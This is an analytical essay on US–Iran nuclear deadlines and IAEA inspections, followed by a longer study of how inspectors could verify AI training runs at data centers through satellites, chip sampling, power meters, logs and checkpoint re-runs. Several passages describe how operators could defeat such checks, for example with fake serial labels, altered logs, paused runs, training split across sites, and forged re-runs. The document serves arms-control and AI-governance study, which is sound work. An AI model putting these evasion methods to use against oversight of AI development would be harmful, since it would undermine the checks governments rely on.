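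Trump had threatened to bomb Iran's bridges and power plants after a deadline in early April. Less than two hours before the deadline, the two governments announced a two-week ceasefire. *President Trump warns Iran of 'last chance' to sign a deal* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Salina Post, describes two more threats that Trump withdrew in May and June.

On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a permanent settlement. It also called for an end to the fighting and the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route that Iran had blocked. The same day Trump said he might resume bombing if he was dissatisfied with how Iran carried out the agreement. The United States was striking Iranian targets again in July. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran 60-day deadline has passed. What does Trump do now?*, found in mid-August that the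 memorandum had achieved none of its aims.

On 3 August Trump called new talks Iran's "last chance" and said he had just canceled "the biggest attack since World War II" at the request of Gulf leaders. He wanted the strait opened first and Iran's nuclear program dealt with afterwards. Iran said publicly that it was only discussing shipping with Oman. American strikes resumed about a month later as the two sides fought for control of the strait, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Vesti Kavkaza.

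| Deadline | Main American or European demand | Was inspection part of it? | Iran's response | Did force come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 60 days, spring 2025 | A deal, later with no enrichment | Yes, to verify a deal | Limits and inspection, but continued enrichment | No; Israel attacked on day 61 |
| "Two weeks", 19 June 2025 | Surrender | No | Talks if the bombing stopped | Yes, on day 3 |
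| 30 days, 28 August 2025 | Access, an account of the uranium, and talks | Yes, centrally | The Cairo agreement | No; sanctions returned on time |
| "10, 15 days", 19 February 2026 | No enrichment, missile limits | Yes, to verify a deal | Limited enrichment under strict inspection | Yes, on day 9 |
| 60 days, 17 June 2026 | A permanent settlement | Left to the talks | Signed, but kept bombed sites closed | Yes, in July |
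| "Last chance", 3 August 2026 | Open the strait, then denuclearize | Not in the first phase | Talks with Oman about shipping | No fixed date; strikes about a month later |

By early December 2026 another deadline was approaching. Trump said on 22 November that he was leaning toward new strikes after the new year if there was no deal, according to The Yeshiva World's *IRAN ULTIMATUM*. On 1 December he said that the United States was no longer seeking a deal. He had not named a date, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*. Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying proposals between the two governments. Iran wanted the American naval blockade lifted, its frozen assets released and the fighting stopped before it would seriously discuss its nuclear program.

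### What the next deadline is worth

Iran cannot reasonably dismiss American threats as bluffs, because the United States has attacked it repeatedly since June 2025. It has less reason to believe that a good answer would prevent an attack, because in June 2025 and February 2026 the bombing began while negotiators had further meetings planned. Trump had not strictly broken his word, since his deadlines of "within two weeks" and "pretty much maximum" both allowed for earlier action. But an Iranian official who counted on having either full period to prepare an offer would have been wrong.

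The withdrawn threats, by contrast, suggested that Iran could let a deadline pass and escape the penalty. Asked about them in August, Trump said he was being patient to spare Iranian lives. His critics thought he doubted that more bombing would work.

Iran's willingness to comply with a demand should depend on how much complying would reduce the risk of attack. If it expects a 90 percent chance of attack if it refuses and a 10 percent chance if it complies, complying removes 80 percentage points of risk. If experience changes those estimates to 60 and 40 percent, complying removes only 20 points, and Iran should be willing to concede only a quarter as much. Attacks during talks raise the risk Iran expects if it complies, and canceled attacks lower the risk it expects if it refuses, so both give it less reason to meet the next deadline.

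An early attack has a military advantage. In June 2025 Israel caught Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists at home, which it might not have managed after a public countdown. But the advantage shrinks with use, because a government surprised during negotiations will disperse its commanders and equipment when the next talks begin.

The timing of the new-year deadline weakens Trump's threat. Democrats, who have tried to restrict money for the war, take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, which makes the threat harder to finance. However, he says he has sent another aircraft carrier. If he meant what he said on 1 December, no Iranian offer could satisfy him, and the deadline would resemble the one the United States gave Saddam Hussein in March 2003.

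### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. With further enrichment, the stock would be enough for about ten (440.9 × 0.6 / 25 = 10.6). Iran also had almost 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium in the same chemical form.

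Most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived the bombing. ThePrint reported in February 2026 that the agency and Western governments believed this, and that diplomats placed much of the material in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. That month the agency saw regular traffic at the tunnel entrance in satellite images and asked to inspect, but Iran did not let it in. Grossi said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That is much weaker evidence than an inventory, particularly because a few trucks could carry the whole stock.

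Under its own standards, the agency should be able to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for 17 months and had lost continuity of knowledge over all the declared material at the bombed plants. Finding the containers would restore only part of that knowledge. If inspectors returned and found 380 kilograms, Iran could say that bombs had destroyed the other 60, and the inspectors might be unable to tell whether that was true. Inspectors faced the same kind of problem in Iraq after it secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, though in Iran the attackers created the problem.

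Inspectors' access also shrank at facilities that had not been bombed. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged nuclear facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. After the second war began, they could visit only Bushehr. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that this was still the case in the quarter before the board met in November. The agency told the board that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, but it did not say that Iran had done so.

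The IAEA told member states in November that it did not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material, though diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels there (CNA, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors would probably have known where it was if the bombing had started a day later.

### Iran's conditions and the fear of targeting

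Iran's terms for readmitting inspectors to the bombed sites have changed several times. In January 2026 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, wanted a special protocol for the damaged sites and a clear statement from the agency about the attacks, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (2026). In February Iran wrote that safeguards could not work normally while the threats continued. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran would allow no access until the war had permanently ended and the United States had met Iran's conditions. Two weeks later Eslami said the agency must first condemn the strikes, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

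The demand for a protocol is hard to take at face value, since Iran signed one in Cairo and then abandoned it. Grossi has also partly given Eslami the condemnation he wants. On the first day of the 2025 war, Grossi said that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, although he has not said that the attackers did wrong.

Iran's security argument is stronger. Gharibabadi said the request to inspect damaged plants was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. Grossi had already rejected the charge that his agency helped the attackers. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) quotes him as saying that no one could believe an agency report would trigger military action.

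Whatever the agency intends, an inspection of the bombed sites would show which halls survived and where the uranium is, which would help someone plan another strike. In November the US military offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear program, which suggests it lacks some of what inspectors would learn. The agency keeps such details confidential, but Iran has to trust every official who sees them.

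Sites closed to inspectors can still be attacked. Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan had been publicly known for years before 2025, so the attackers didn't need an inspector to find them. World Israel News' *Trump says US can defeat Iran at will* (2026) reports Trump's promise that any new strikes will include Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz whose contents are uncertain because inspectors have never entered it.

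Iran's ambassador called safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible". Western governments reply that no technical reason bars access, and the American ambassador told the board that "safeguards obligations are not optional", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Rubble and unexploded bombs could justify some delay, but they cannot explain why Iran did not accept the agency's February offer to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, away from any damaged building. Fear of another attack could explain it, because the design would help an attacker.

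For the same reason, Iran's refusals are now poor evidence that it has diverted uranium. Suppose that before any bombing, 95 percent of guilty states and 40 percent of innocent ones would refuse a given inspection. A refusal would then raise a 40 percent suspicion of diversion to 61 percent. If bombing increases the refusal rate among innocent states to 85 percent, a refusal raises the same suspicion to only 43 percent.

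In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new measures, so the referral gives Iran little reason to change its mind.

### Whether the strikes were justified

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that American agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. In June Trump said she was wrong, and she then stressed that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to. Grossi said that month that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

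The best argument for the June 2025 strikes is about Iran's capability rather than its intentions. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has already undergone most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, so if Iran had decided to build one, it could have moved faster than other governments could notice and respond. No one had monitored its centrifuge production since 2021, and it had never given a credible account of its past undeclared work. Israel also said it had intelligence of recent progress on weapon designs, though it has not published enough for outsiders to judge. Iranian officials have said the strikes stopped the country's known enrichment. In October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025.

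The argument from capability also supports keeping inspectors in place. Before the attack, they were visiting the enrichment plants almost daily and could have raised the alarm if Iran had begun to remove the uranium enriched to 60 percent. The strikes wrecked the plants but left most of that uranium, which was more dangerous because Iran could enrich it further in a small hidden plant. Critics also object that Iran had offered limits and inspection, that a meeting was two days away, and that a preventive attack of this kind was illegal. An American or Israeli official could answer that Iran had never offered to give up enrichment, and that two more days of talks would not have changed this.

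The case for the war of 2026 is weaker. By then the known enrichment plants were out of operation, and in October 2025 Grossi had seen no sign of substantive work at the bombed sites. Nobody could verify Iran's uranium stock, and the government would not let inspectors near it. That danger was real, but it was largely a result of the first attack. By December 2026, after nine months of war and blockade, the uranium had still not been found, and Iran had closed all the undamaged sites that inspectors could still visit in February, except Bushehr.

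## What a short-notice inspection of a data center could establish

Inspectors at a data center could find out fairly quickly how much computing the site is capable of, but it would be much harder to learn what it had actually computed. A government might demand a visit because it suspects a secret *training run*, the computation that sets an AI model's parameters. Satellite images show a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and power supply but not what the chips are doing, just as they showed traffic at the tunnel entrance at Isfahan but not what was inside the mountain.

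### What satellites and power data show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compares images of two sites with public statements about them. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt (MW) data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. An image from the day before supported this, showing disturbed earth and the outline of the site. The following April Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its timetable also slipped. It had promised to open in 2025 and now expected to finish the first phase in December 2026. Analysts could use images in the same way to test a rival's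 claim that a hall is still unfinished.

The other site is Colossus, which the AI company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. A new substation there was as large as one whose capacity the local utility had published, so the study inferred that it could supply about 150 MW. The utility's figures confirmed this. Estimating power from the number and type of cooling units was less precise, giving 200 to 500 MW compared with a published figure of 300 MW. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although permits were being offered for only 15. By October, after public complaints, a satellite image showed 12.

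A data center's power draw is a poor measure of its computing capacity unless analysts know which chips it uses. *Google Omaha*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one Google site draws 237 MW and has the computing capacity of 199,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch expects the site to draw 395 MW and have the capacity of 904,000 H100s by 2028, so each megawatt would support about 2.7 times as much computing.

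Estimates of power also differ. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to detect pollution from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis. It puts the site's computing demand at nearly 1,000 MW, while Epoch AI has listed 1,246 MW. The pollution shows that the plant is running but not what the electricity is for. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's thermal images show when a site starts up and which parts of it draw power. SatVu sells the images, but the claim is plausible because working chips give off a lot of heat. They do so whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, so thermal images don't show what the electricity is for either.

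Satellites are much less useful at small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for satellite detection at about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place beside a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program found every larger site but missed all four smaller ones.

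The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious and doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers without already knowing where to look. Both assessments may be right, because recognizing a data center in a chosen image is easier than finding one in a whole country. Software that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 100,000 industrial buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. Electricity records could narrow the search, since a data center draws a high, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories.

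### A visit, step by step

Inspectors would start with documents. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that an operator hand over its list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The proposal is meant for American export controls, under which the government already holds some records of who bought which chips, but a suspicious rival would have no such records. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests hardware inventories modeled on the itemized lists that nuclear plants send the IAEA. Krawec rates their feasibility as low because no international body can compel operators to file them. In a crisis, inspectors might therefore receive the operator's list only on arrival and have nothing to check it against.

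Inspectors can check an operator's chip list by sampling serial numbers at random. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips, of which 5,000 are dummies or missing. Checking 46 chips gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of those 5,000, according to the sampling formula that the IAEA uses for uranium containers. At ten minutes a chip, one team could do this in a day. The sample tests whether the listed chips are there, but it can't reveal chips that the operator left off the list. Listed chips that are missing matter too, because they may be training a model somewhere else.

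Fake labels can deceive inspectors who check only serial numbers. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet, test whether machines work and look for altered labels.

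**Tracing network links.** Inspectors could trace the cables and switches between servers to learn which chips could work together on one model. Chips that train a model have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, which could answer text questions but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Tracing the main links would probably take days at a large site. The findings would apply only to those days, because staff could change the connections before or after the visit.

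**Measuring power.** A meter on the main supply shows within minutes how heavily the site is being used. Inspectors can also compare the reading with the power the declared chips should draw, which is one way to detect undeclared chips. But at a 100 MW site, a 5 percent error in that comparison could hide 5 MW, enough for about 5,000 H100s. Inspectors would want to bring their own meter, because a badly calibrated one would give a false reading.

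Inspectors can look for undeclared rooms by comparing the floor plan with the building and following power and cooling lines to where they end. This could take hours in one building and much longer on a campus. If they find nothing, they have shown only that the chips are not in the places they searched. The demand may also define the site too narrowly. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, so access to a single named building could leave out most of the chips.

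**Copying logs.** The computers that assign work to the chips usually record which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips. Inspectors might copy these records in hours but would need weeks to analyze them. The operator controls the software that writes the logs and could alter them. Wasil and colleagues list such tampering as a way to defeat an inspection. They suggest that governments require chips that keep their own activity logs, and think inspectors would probably need such chips to detect a forbidden training run. Chips already in use would need to be replaced or modified.

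**Interviewing staff.** Engineers know things that meters can't measure, such as why a project had a code name. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider interviews simple and well precedented, but say their value depends on how well the people involved can lie. Staff may also refuse to be interviewed alone, as most did in Iraq. An innocent engineer may seem evasive because she is protecting trade secrets or doesn't know what other teams are running.

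Inspectors also need enough expertise to recognize a bad answer. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that governments could carry out physical inspections of this kind today. Its main reservation is that the inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

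### How much computing was possible

The number of chips limits the size of any training run, which researchers measure in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The calculation is simple:

FLOP = chips × speed × utilization × seconds

Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, about 990 trillion for an H100 at 16-bit precision. Utilization is the share of that speed that does useful work. For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilization:

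100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

This is a realistic maximum. At full utilization, which operators do not reach in practice, the figure would be 7.7 × 10^26. The H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so an operator that trained a model that way could exceed a maximum calculated for 16-bit work. If shipping records showed that the chips had been in place for only 30 days, the realistic maximum would fall to about 1 × 10^26.

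A chip count shows the maximum computing a site could have done, but not how the chips were used. They could have been used to train one very large model, train several small ones or answer customers' questions, or they could have sat idle. If the maximum is less than the suspected training run would have needed, that is good evidence that the run did not happen at that site. A maximum well above that amount leaves the suspicion about as strong as before.

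Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals that would ban training above a fixed limit. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and what inspectors can establish depends heavily on which one applies. The table assumes H100s at 40 percent utilization and about one kilowatt per chip.

| Limit | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Power for those chips |
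|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 325 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 3,250 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 32,500 | 32 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10 months | 325,000 | 325 MW |

If training runs were limited to 10^27 operations, inspectors could concentrate on a few huge sites, and a run that broke the limit would take months even there. With a limit of 10^25, a site with 100,000 chips could start and finish a forbidden run between two weekly visits. A site with 3,250 chips could also break that limit in about three months, and it would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

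### From capacity to danger

The easiest question for inspectors to answer is whether the site is large enough for the suspected program. They could do so in days by sampling serial numbers, measuring power use and searching the rooms, though they would have to allow for some hidden chips.

Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether training is under way during their visit. Heavy traffic between thousands of chips suggests training, and inspectors could ask to see which programs are running. But operators routinely save copies of a model during training, so they could stop a run when inspectors arrived and resume it later. The sudden drop in power use would look suspicious unless the operators ran other work instead. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would have difficulty telling one kind of work from another by power use if a government were trying to mislead them. Harack,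 Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules about what data centers compute are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their forecast depends on equipment that has yet to be built and installed in data centers.

A run that ended last month is even harder to detect. The local utility's records might show that the site ran at full load throughout the period, but a busy commercial site would do the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 percent of sites that had hidden a run would show a full load, as would 80 percent of sites that had not. Inspectors who had put the chance of a hidden run at 40 percent would then raise it only to 44 percent after seeing a full load. They could learn more from an audit that compared the declared workloads with the chips' available hours and re-ran some of those workloads.

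Past work is much easier to detect at a nuclear site than at a data center, because uranium particles can survive for years, as they did at Varamin. A chip that has trained a model looks no different from one that has run a model for customers. The model itself is a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Staff could copy it elsewhere and delete the original before a visit.

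Even so, erasing every trace would not be easy. A large run involves many people, purchases and messages, and some of the records are held outside the building. The operator would also have to explain any gap in the logs, though companies sometimes delete old logs for ordinary reasons. And a government that wants to use the model has to keep a copy somewhere.

Under the INF treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Watching the gate of a data center would not be enough, because a model can be sent out over a network cable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, with visits when something looks wrong. Such monitoring would record evidence before anyone had a reason to delete it, but it has to be in place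 before suspicion arises.

The hardest question is how capable or dangerous the resulting model is. To answer it, inspectors would need to test the model itself, not just examine the building, and be sure that the operator had given them the right one. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is still young. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide, because better methods let developers achieve more with the same amount. Chemical inspectors can check whether a banned substance is present, but as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Two governments could disagree about that even if they had a complete and honest account of the training run.

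### Training across several sites

All this assumes that the computing happens in one building. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one. Harack and colleagues also assume, to be safe, that spreading the computing out this way will soon reduce efficiency only slightly.

A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,500 H100s. If an operator split it among ten sites and lost 20 percent of its efficiency, each site would need about 4,100 chips and draw roughly 4 MW, too little for satellites to detect the site reliably. An inspector at one site would calculate that it could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and might wrongly rule out the suspected run. Inspectors would need to know where the other sites are and how much data passes between them.

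For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, which makes tracking easier, but many chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20 million produced may have no traceable owner. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain at most about a million chips, and probably fewer, because the untraced chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

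*Reinforcement learning* makes it even harder to draw conclusions from one building. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust its parameters to favor the attempts that score well. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is *inference*, the same process a model uses to answer customers. An operator could produce the attempts at several ordinary-looking sites and adjust the parameters at another. Limits on this stage of training may also be much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could perform in about 42 minutes.

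A data center can also run a dangerous model that was trained elsewhere. If a government fears what a rival's AI system will do, evidence that a site has never hosted a large training run offers little reassurance, because the rival could copy a finished model there in a few hours.

### Secrecy and managed access

An operator that is hiding nothing still has good reasons to refuse a visit. Inspectors might see or copy a valuable model, the code that trained it or customers' private data. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will also use AI chips for secret work, and regard the trade-off between transparency and security as the central political problem for some agreements. A map of the power and cooling lines could also help an attacker choose targets. That objection is weaker at large sites, because anyone can buy satellite images showing substations like those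 in Memphis, but the layout of the halls may still be secret.

Managed access can remove some of these risks. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to establish that no forbidden training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are working on. The host could turn off screens and keep inspectors away from the controls while letting them choose which serial numbers to read. Inspectors could use instruments that both governments had examined and leave them behind, taking away only agreed results. Krawec proposes keeping hardware inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

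Inspectors could also stay outside the most secret rooms and measure what goes in and out. According to the draft agreement on superintelligence, power, heat and network traffic at a site's edge can give "some clues" to its operations. These measurements could put an upper bound on how much a closed room was computing, though they would not show what it was computing. Suppose the host closes a hall to inspectors, and the hall draws enough power for 10,000 H100s. In 90 days those chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little to break a limit of 10^26 alone but three times a limit of 10^25. The closed hall would therefore be acceptable under the higher limit if it weren't working with chips elsewhere, which inspectors could help to check by measuring its network traffic.

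Under the lower limit, the host would have to open the hall or shut it down. The draft agreement likewise requires operators to turn off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and to let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. That would prevent a forbidden run, but an innocent host would lose the use of its most secret computers and might refuse the inspection to avoid that loss.

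## What an audit of declared computing could establish

Auditors can count a data center's chips to estimate how much it could have computed, but to learn what it actually computed they also need the operator's account of its work and a way to test that account. *Compute accounting* means checking whether the declared workloads account for the hours a site's chips could have run. If confirmed work fills nearly all of those hours, too little time is left for a large hidden training run.

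### From the declaration to the re-run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design for governments that want to check each other's training runs, and many current proposals build on it. The operator declares its chips and what they computed. For each training run, it keeps a transcript containing the settings, the training data in order, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training.

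The operator keeps these files and gives the auditors a *hash* of each one, a short code computed from its contents. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, but any change to the file would produce a different hash. The operator therefore commits itself to one version of events before it knows what the auditors will check.

In Shavit's design, software built into the chips also pauses them at random moments and stores a hash of the part of the model in memory at the time. The operator can't predict these moments, so it can't swap in a harmless model beforehand. Auditors later pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask for the transcript for each one.

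They then choose pairs of neighboring checkpoints and repeat the training from the earlier one to the later one on a machine both sides trust. If the result is close to the later checkpoint, the run probably happened as declared. For a model that answered users, Baker and colleagues propose re-running a random sample of the users' questions.

How much auditors must re-run depends on how often the operator saved its work. Suppose a run used 10.8 million chip-hours, the operator saved 1,000 checkpoints, and 5 percent of the segments between them are false. To have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one false segment, auditors must re-run about 45 segments, which would take 500 similar chips about 40 days. With 100,000 checkpoints, the same test would take about ten hours. But at two terabytes per checkpoint, the operator would have to store 200,000 terabytes instead of 2,000.

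Larger runs are easier to catch because they involve more chips. Shavit calculated that auditors at an operator with 100,000 H100s would have to examine about 24,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP) within a month. They would have to examine about 770 for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 60 for one slightly above 10^26. These figures apply only to runs at least twice the limit. He estimated that about 230 inspectors could watch ten million chips for runs of 10^25 FLOP, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

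### The hours left over

Ten thousand H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the auditors confirm work that accounts for 95 percent of them. The remaining 1.08 million chip-hours, at 40 percent utilization, could supply:

1,080,000 × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Whether this is good enough depends on the rule.

| Limit on a training run | Unexplained share needed to reach it in 90 days | Result with 5% unexplained |
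|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.2% | A violation is possible |
| 10^25 FLOP | 32% | No violation in the unexplained hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | More than the whole site | No violation in the unexplained hours |

The site could not have exceeded a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because all its chips could perform only about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The audit is most useful for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, which the chips could exceed over the whole period but not during the unexplained hours alone.

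At the same rate, the computing done in one site's unexplained hours would total 10^25 FLOP after about 19 months. Sixty-five such sites working on one model could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, although each would pass its own audit. Auditors would therefore need to total the unexplained hours across sites and over time.

The 95 percent figure is an estimate, and an operator could inflate it by exaggerating how much computing its declared work needed, for example by claiming to have run the same job more often than it did. Baker and colleagues would look for such duplicates, but honest estimates are also difficult because a chip's utilization can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent. If the declared work needed 20 percent fewer hours than the operator claimed, the unexplained share would rise from 5 to 24 percent, enough for 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

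### When a re-run does not match

Repeating a training segment rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because small random differences in the hardware build up. Auditors therefore have to accept an approximate match, and they can set the tolerance too tight or too loose. If 1 percent of honest segments fail by chance, auditors who check 46 segments at an innocent site have a 37 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating the failed segments would clear up random errors, but not those caused by a lasting difference between the operator's chips and the auditors'.

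Baker and colleagues think this randomness can be controlled with little overhead when a model is answering users. In some training experiments, it was small compared with the signs of cheating. Deliberate forgery is a harder problem. Shavit reports that other researchers fooled the original version of the re-running test, and that no version is yet provably secure. Reinforcement learning makes forgery harder to prevent because the model helps generate its own training data, so the operator can't commit to that data in advance.

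If the findings remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a clarification request and a focused investigation. The auditors could then demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the chips or partial penalties.

### A machine both sides trust

The operator will worry that its models might leak from the auditors' machine, and the auditors will worry that the operator might tamper with the results. Scher and Thiergart use the term *mutually trusted data center* for a site that all parties believe is secure enough not to leak the work they re-run there. They call such infrastructure "a tall order".

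Baker and colleagues propose that the auditors and the operator share control of the machine. The auditors would supply and guard the chips, while the operator would control the room, block radio signals and check what people carried out. The operator would load its real files onto the machine, which would compare them with the earlier hashes and re-run the samples. The auditors might receive only a pass or fail result.

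This protects secrets but prevents the auditors from following up an odd result. They could do more if they saw intermediate results. Baker and colleagues mention a suggestion by Harack and colleagues at Oxford that volunteers could do this work in physical isolation.

The auditors may also need the same type of chip as the operator, because results vary between chip types. An American auditor checking a Chinese site might then have to rely on a manufacturer it distrusts. The auditor could ask the operator to convert its code for other chips, but that would take longer and make the results less likely to match exactly.

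### Six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and argue that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it needs | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips that run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Early versions on the H100 and some other chips | Protection against a government that owns the chips |
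| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices that record data passing between chips or servers | Designs | Suitable devices, and a way to match traffic to declared work |
| Power and other sensors | Sensors on chips or racks, and trusted machines for re-runs | Laboratory measurements | Reliable estimates of computing, and the trusted machines |
| Whistleblowers | Safe, private contact with staff | Programs in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
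| Interviews | Access to staff | Long practice in arms control | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Existing agencies | Evidence that other countries can check |

The chip features are the most mature of the technical layers, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted some of them for confidential safety tests. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the H100's version still needs research before governments can rely on it. If the flaws are in the hardware, operators may have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

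Technicians can add some taps and sensors to existing chips, which avoids that expense. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the device is only a schematic design so far. To reach a small margin of error, governments might need to make and install a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of them.

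The layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors may both rely on the same trusted machines, so someone who compromised those machines could defeat both layers. The layers that rely on people work best when many people know about a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, but a government could restrict a secret training run to a few loyal staff. It will need fewer people as AI systems do more of the engineering.

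### What a power meter can miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested whether a power meter could show how much computing had taken place on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The same reading can fit very different amounts of work, because the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's operating speed.

In experiments, a power reading could miss hidden work equal to 41 percent of the machine's capacity, even assuming that the declared work really ran and the auditor could confirm its number format. The theoretical upper bound was 116 percent. It can exceed 100 percent because some simple formats run faster than the declared one. If the hidden work used the 16-bit format common in training, the bound was 66 percent.

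The bound fell to 5.9 percent only if the auditor knew the chip's operating speed and could re-run the declared work accurately. The hidden work also had to resemble one of two kinds the researchers had measured, and the chip could not be starting cold. Kimpson and colleagues say auditors have no deployable way to observe the operating speed.

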